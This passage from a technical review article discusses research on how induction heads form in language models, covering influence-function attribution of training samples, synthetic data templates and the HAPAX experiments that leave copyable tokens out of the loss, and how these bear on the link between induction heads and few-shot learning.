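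The ablations also suggest that induction heads explain only part of the natural-text model's advantage at 1B. On the short tasks, the intact natural-text model outscores the intact forward-copy model by 4.8 percentage points. With the top heads removed from both, the natural-text model scores about 16.1% and the forward-copy model about 13.0%, so roughly two thirds of the gap remains.

### Tracing induction heads back to training samples

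Random snippets are one guess about what kind of text produces induction heads. The researchers behind *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, instead searched real training data for the samples that had helped most. They used influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how a model would change if one training sample counted slightly more. For a sample $z$ and a head with weights $\theta$, the score is

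$$I(z)=-\nabla_\theta f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

$L(z)$ is the model's loss on the sample $z$, and $f$ measures how much the head raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences. $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$ estimates how extra training on the sample would move the head's weights. $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and its inverse reduces movement where the loss curves sharply. The dot product of this movement and the gradient of $f$ gives the expected change in copying.

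Suppose a head has only two weights, and extra training on a sample would move them by 0.02 and −0.01. If copying improves by 3 per unit of the first weight and by 1 per unit of the second, the sample's score is (3 × 0.02) + (1 × −0.01) = 0.05, so training on it should improve copying slightly.

The full matrix is too large to compute, so the Peking team approximated it and considered only the head's own weights. Their estimate therefore leaves out any help a sample gives an induction head indirectly, by improving the previous-token head that feeds it.

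The team scored every training sample from the period in which the strongest induction head formed, in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. For the 14M model, this meant about a million samples from updates 1,000 to 1,999. The team then retrained the models, in some runs preventing them from learning from roughly the highest-scoring tenth of the samples and in others inserting duplicates of those samples. Removal delayed or weakened the head and duplication made it form sooner, while removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect. All the models eventually reached similar scores, so the selected samples mainly affected how quickly the head formed. This is unsurprising because the other nine tenths also contain repetition.

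The highest-scoring samples are very repetitive, and many are barely readable. They include XML files with long strings of encoded data, mathematical text in LaTeX, program code, database rows, and a passage of "Aczg" repeated over and over. In the 14M model, the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Samples found using one induction head also strengthened the others.

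The team also applied the method to two OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Repetition in their top samples was often looser, such as lists of months and figures, or search phrases that differed by one letter. Retraining the models would have cost too much, so it isn't known how much these samples matter for them.

Duplicating the top samples helped less when the team scored samples only by whether the head attended to the right token than when the score included what the head wrote to the output. This supports one of the results from clamping. Singh and colleagues identified copying to the output as one of three subcircuits, and the model apparently has to learn both this and where to attend from the training text.

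### A sudden rise from an even supply

Although the induction score rose steeply, the influential samples were spread evenly across the period. The team replaced the influential samples from updates 1,400 to 1,500 with others from before, during or after the steepest rise. Samples from all three periods worked better than random replacements. This rules out the simplest explanation for the sudden appearance of induction heads, a chance run of unusually repetitive text in the training data.

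The even spread is expected, though, because Pythia's training text is shuffled. Repetitive samples should be about as common at update 1,950 as at update 1,050, so the sudden rise must come from how the model responds to the data. The Peking team suggests that progress accumulates steadily and the head appears once the model has seen enough tokens. This agrees with the product model of Singh and colleagues, in which all the parts improve throughout but have little effect until they work together.

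The number of tokens can't be all that matters. When the team prevented the model from learning from a random 95% of the samples in the period, the induction score still rose noticeably. If only tokens counted, progress should have been 20 times slower. Ignoring those samples is roughly like using a batch one twentieth the size, and the law of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that this would require only about three times as many updates.

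### Synthetic samples from a smaller model

The Peking team also tested whether a small model can help find useful training text for a larger one. They gave the 2,000 highest-scoring samples from the 14M model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which described about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate new text from them. The team then inserted 10,000 to 100,000 generated samples into each model's training and measured induction scores at the end of the period when the heads form.

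| Model | Templates from | Score without | Score with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | +2.6% |

Samples based on the 14M model helped the 160M model more than samples based on the 160M model itself. The team takes this as strong evidence that the useful patterns are the same at every size. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a small model to choose data for a larger one, but the last two rows could also differ because DeepSeek-V3 happened to write better templates the first time. The model sizes also span a factor of only about 11.

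Synthetic samples worked better than natural ones when there were few of them. In the 14M model, they worked better up to 50,000 samples, but natural samples were better at 100,000, probably because the templates offered too little variety.

In the runs with natural samples, in-context learning increased and decreased along with the induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* presents this as direct causal evidence that induction heads are a foundation of in-context learning, although it allows for hidden confounders. The only measure of in-context learning was a version of the token-loss difference, which compares the loss at token 500 with the average over the first 50 tokens. Training on more repetitive text should improve this measure directly, because it teaches the model to predict repeated tokens. The team didn't test few-shot tasks, which models this small can hardly do.

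### Leaving copyable tokens out of the loss

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tests the link with few-shot learning most directly. A team led from Northeastern University trained a model on ordinary text but ignored its loss on tokens it could have copied. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.

Under this rule, the model isn't trained to predict a token if that token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the context. In the sentence "Mrs Dursley met Mrs Potter and Mrs Dursley left", the rule excludes only the second "Dursley". The second and third "Mrs" still count, because neither completes a repeated pair. Excluded tokens stay in the model's input. The main HAPAX model had a billion parameters and the same settings as Pythia. The rule excluded 13.2 billion of its 41.7 billion training tokens, or 31.7%.

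HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also gives the model an incentive to avoid repetition. If "Mrs" has already occurred in the text, the token after the next "Mrs" counts toward the loss only if it has not followed "Mrs" before. Copying an earlier successor is therefore always wrong among the tokens that count, and the model can lower its loss by learning not to do it. The Northeastern team notes this incentive, and it affects how to interpret the results on few-shot tasks.

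The HAPAX model was much worse at copying than an ordinary model. The team wrote a sequence of 25 random tokens twice and had each model predict the last token. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower. When asked for the first of three listed words, the ordinary model scored 94.9% and the HAPAX model 19.1%.

As a control, the team trained another model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 updates, it got 93.5% of the random sequences right, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX, so the drop was not simply the result of training on fewer tokens. HAPAX seems to have regained some copying ability after that. If the ordinary model stayed near 94%, a fall of 66% leaves the HAPAX model with roughly 30% at the end.

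Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and prefix matching developed gradually over about 1,800 updates. Two more pairs of runs on different hardware gave similar results, with 8 and 9 heads above 80% in the ordinary models and 1 and 2 in the HAPAX models.

The team found a partial explanation for the remaining prefix matching by taking a layer's output, which contained previous-token information, from a partly trained model and feeding it into the later layers of an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. So a few heads are slightly biased towards prefix matching before training, and previous-token heads also form for other reasons.

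### Answers that are not in the prompt

The Northeastern team tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks with five examples each, such as naming a country's capital. Copying can't solve such a task unless the right answer appears in the examples. This often happens by chance in tasks with only a few possible answers, so the team also tested each task with prompts whose examples never contained the right answer.

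| Model | Usual prompts | Right answer kept out of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1B | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| HAPAX, 1B | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| Stricter HAPAX, 1B | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| Ordinary, 2.8B | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| HAPAX, 2.8B | 25.2% | 30.3% |

With the usual prompts, the first two models had a statistically significant difference on 22 tasks, and HAPAX did better on 13 of them. When the right answer was kept out of the prompts, HAPAX did better on 26 of 28.

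The second comparison favors HAPAX because keeping the answer out of the examples rewards a model for not repeating what it has read. This is clearest in the sentiment task, where the answer is either "positive" or "negative". If the right answer is "negative", all five examples must be labeled "positive". The ordinary model was right on 2.7% of these prompts and the HAPAX model on 36.8%. On the usual prompts, the ordinary model scored 64.6% and the HAPAX model 17.4%. Neither result is strong evidence of which model understands sentiment better.

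Tasks with many possible answers are a fairer test, because the right answer is rarely among the examples. On four tasks about word forms and meanings, such as plurals and antonyms, the ordinary model averaged 30.3% and the HAPAX model 39.8% with the usual prompts. For capitals, the scores were 29.6% and 42.3%. Excluding the right answer from the examples barely changed these scores. HAPAX clearly didn't prevent models from learning in context, but I would not conclude that it makes them better few-shot learners, because the ordinary model may still have lost points by copying wrong answers from the examples.

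The timing is also evidence against a close link. When the right answer was kept out of the examples, both kinds of model in the two extra pairs of runs stayed below 3% until update 3,000 (about 6.3 billion tokens), then improved together. The ordinary models had gone through their phase change well before then. Yin and Steinhardt saw few-shot accuracy start to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, but they did not keep the right answer out of the examples, so some of that early improvement may have been copying.

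The stricter version of HAPAX also leaves a token out of the loss if the token completes a pair that merely resembles an earlier one, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss and lowered accuracy on random repetition by 89%. With the usual prompts, the stricter model did better than the ordinary one on only 7 of the 24 tasks where they differed significantly. With the right answer kept out of the prompt, it did better on 16 of 26, but its average was still lower.

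Its results varied widely by task. It translated single words better than the ordinary model (7.9% against 4.3%) and did about as well on capitals, but its accuracy on plurals fell from 63.9% to 23.4%. The similarity threshold was deliberately loose, so the rule probably also removed many tokens unrelated to copying. The Northeastern team treats this version as a stress test.

### Why the team changed the loss and not the heads

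The Northeastern team first tried to suppress induction heads by penalising prefix-matching attention on the training text. This lowered prefix-matching scores, but the model still learned to copy random sequences. Its heads attended one position past the usual target, probably because previous-token heads had stored the target's identity there. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* also relies on a penalty for induction-like attention, and it warrants caution because a low prefix-matching score in a penalised model doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped copying.

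In another attempt, the team reset the weights of any head whose score exceeded 0.3. A model with 160 million parameters then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. Training seems to produce the circuit as long as copying lowers the loss.

### Copying, few-shot learning and the 2022 hypothesis

The three experiments measured different things, and each has its own main confound.

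| Experiment | Induction heads | In-context learning | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random copies added | Slightly more at small sizes, fewer at 1B | No gain on few-shot tasks, and a loss at 1B | Less natural text |
| Influential samples duplicated or removed | Formed sooner or later | Token-loss difference changed with them | The measure rewards copying |
| Copyable tokens left out of the loss | Fewer and weaker | Token-loss difference collapsed, few-shot learning survived | Training also discouraged repetition |

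For literal copying, the second and third experiments and Wang and Murfet's reweighting experiment all show that repetition builds induction heads when it counts towards the loss. Bi-Induct is only a weak exception, because its snippets added little copying practice to text that was already full of repetition.

The apparent conflict over in-context learning comes mostly from the token-loss difference. In the ordinary models of the extra HAPAX runs, this difference peaked at about 0.45 nats at update 1,600 and settled at about 0.42. In the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero and later became negative. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* judges in-context learning by this measure alone. The HAPAX models would seem to have none by this measure, yet they could complete few-shot tasks. When the Northeastern team calculated the difference only for tokens that copying couldn't predict, the sudden rise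 disappeared even in the ordinary model, and the HAPAX model did at least as well.

Olsson and colleagues were therefore largely right about the quantity they measured. Their hypothesis explains few-shot learning much less well, because models can learn to do it without the phase change and with few strong induction heads. Function-vector heads formed in the HAPAX models and mattered more for few-shot tasks than the remaining prefix-matching heads.

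Removing just two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX models were less sensitive to such removals. An ordinary model may thus depend on parts of the induction circuit for tasks that a differently trained model can do in another way.

The results are also consistent with the broadest version of the hypothesis, since Olsson and colleagues counted heads that match similar tokens as induction heads. HAPAX targets exact repetition, and heads that copy whole words still formed about as strongly as usual. The stricter version of HAPAX was meant to reduce looser copying too, but its poor results could come from ignoring more than half of the training tokens. Training a model with a random 52.5% of tokens ignored for the whole run would help show whether the poor results came from reduced copying or from the ignored tokens. The HAPAX team's random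 control ignored only 31.7% and stopped after 5,000 updates.
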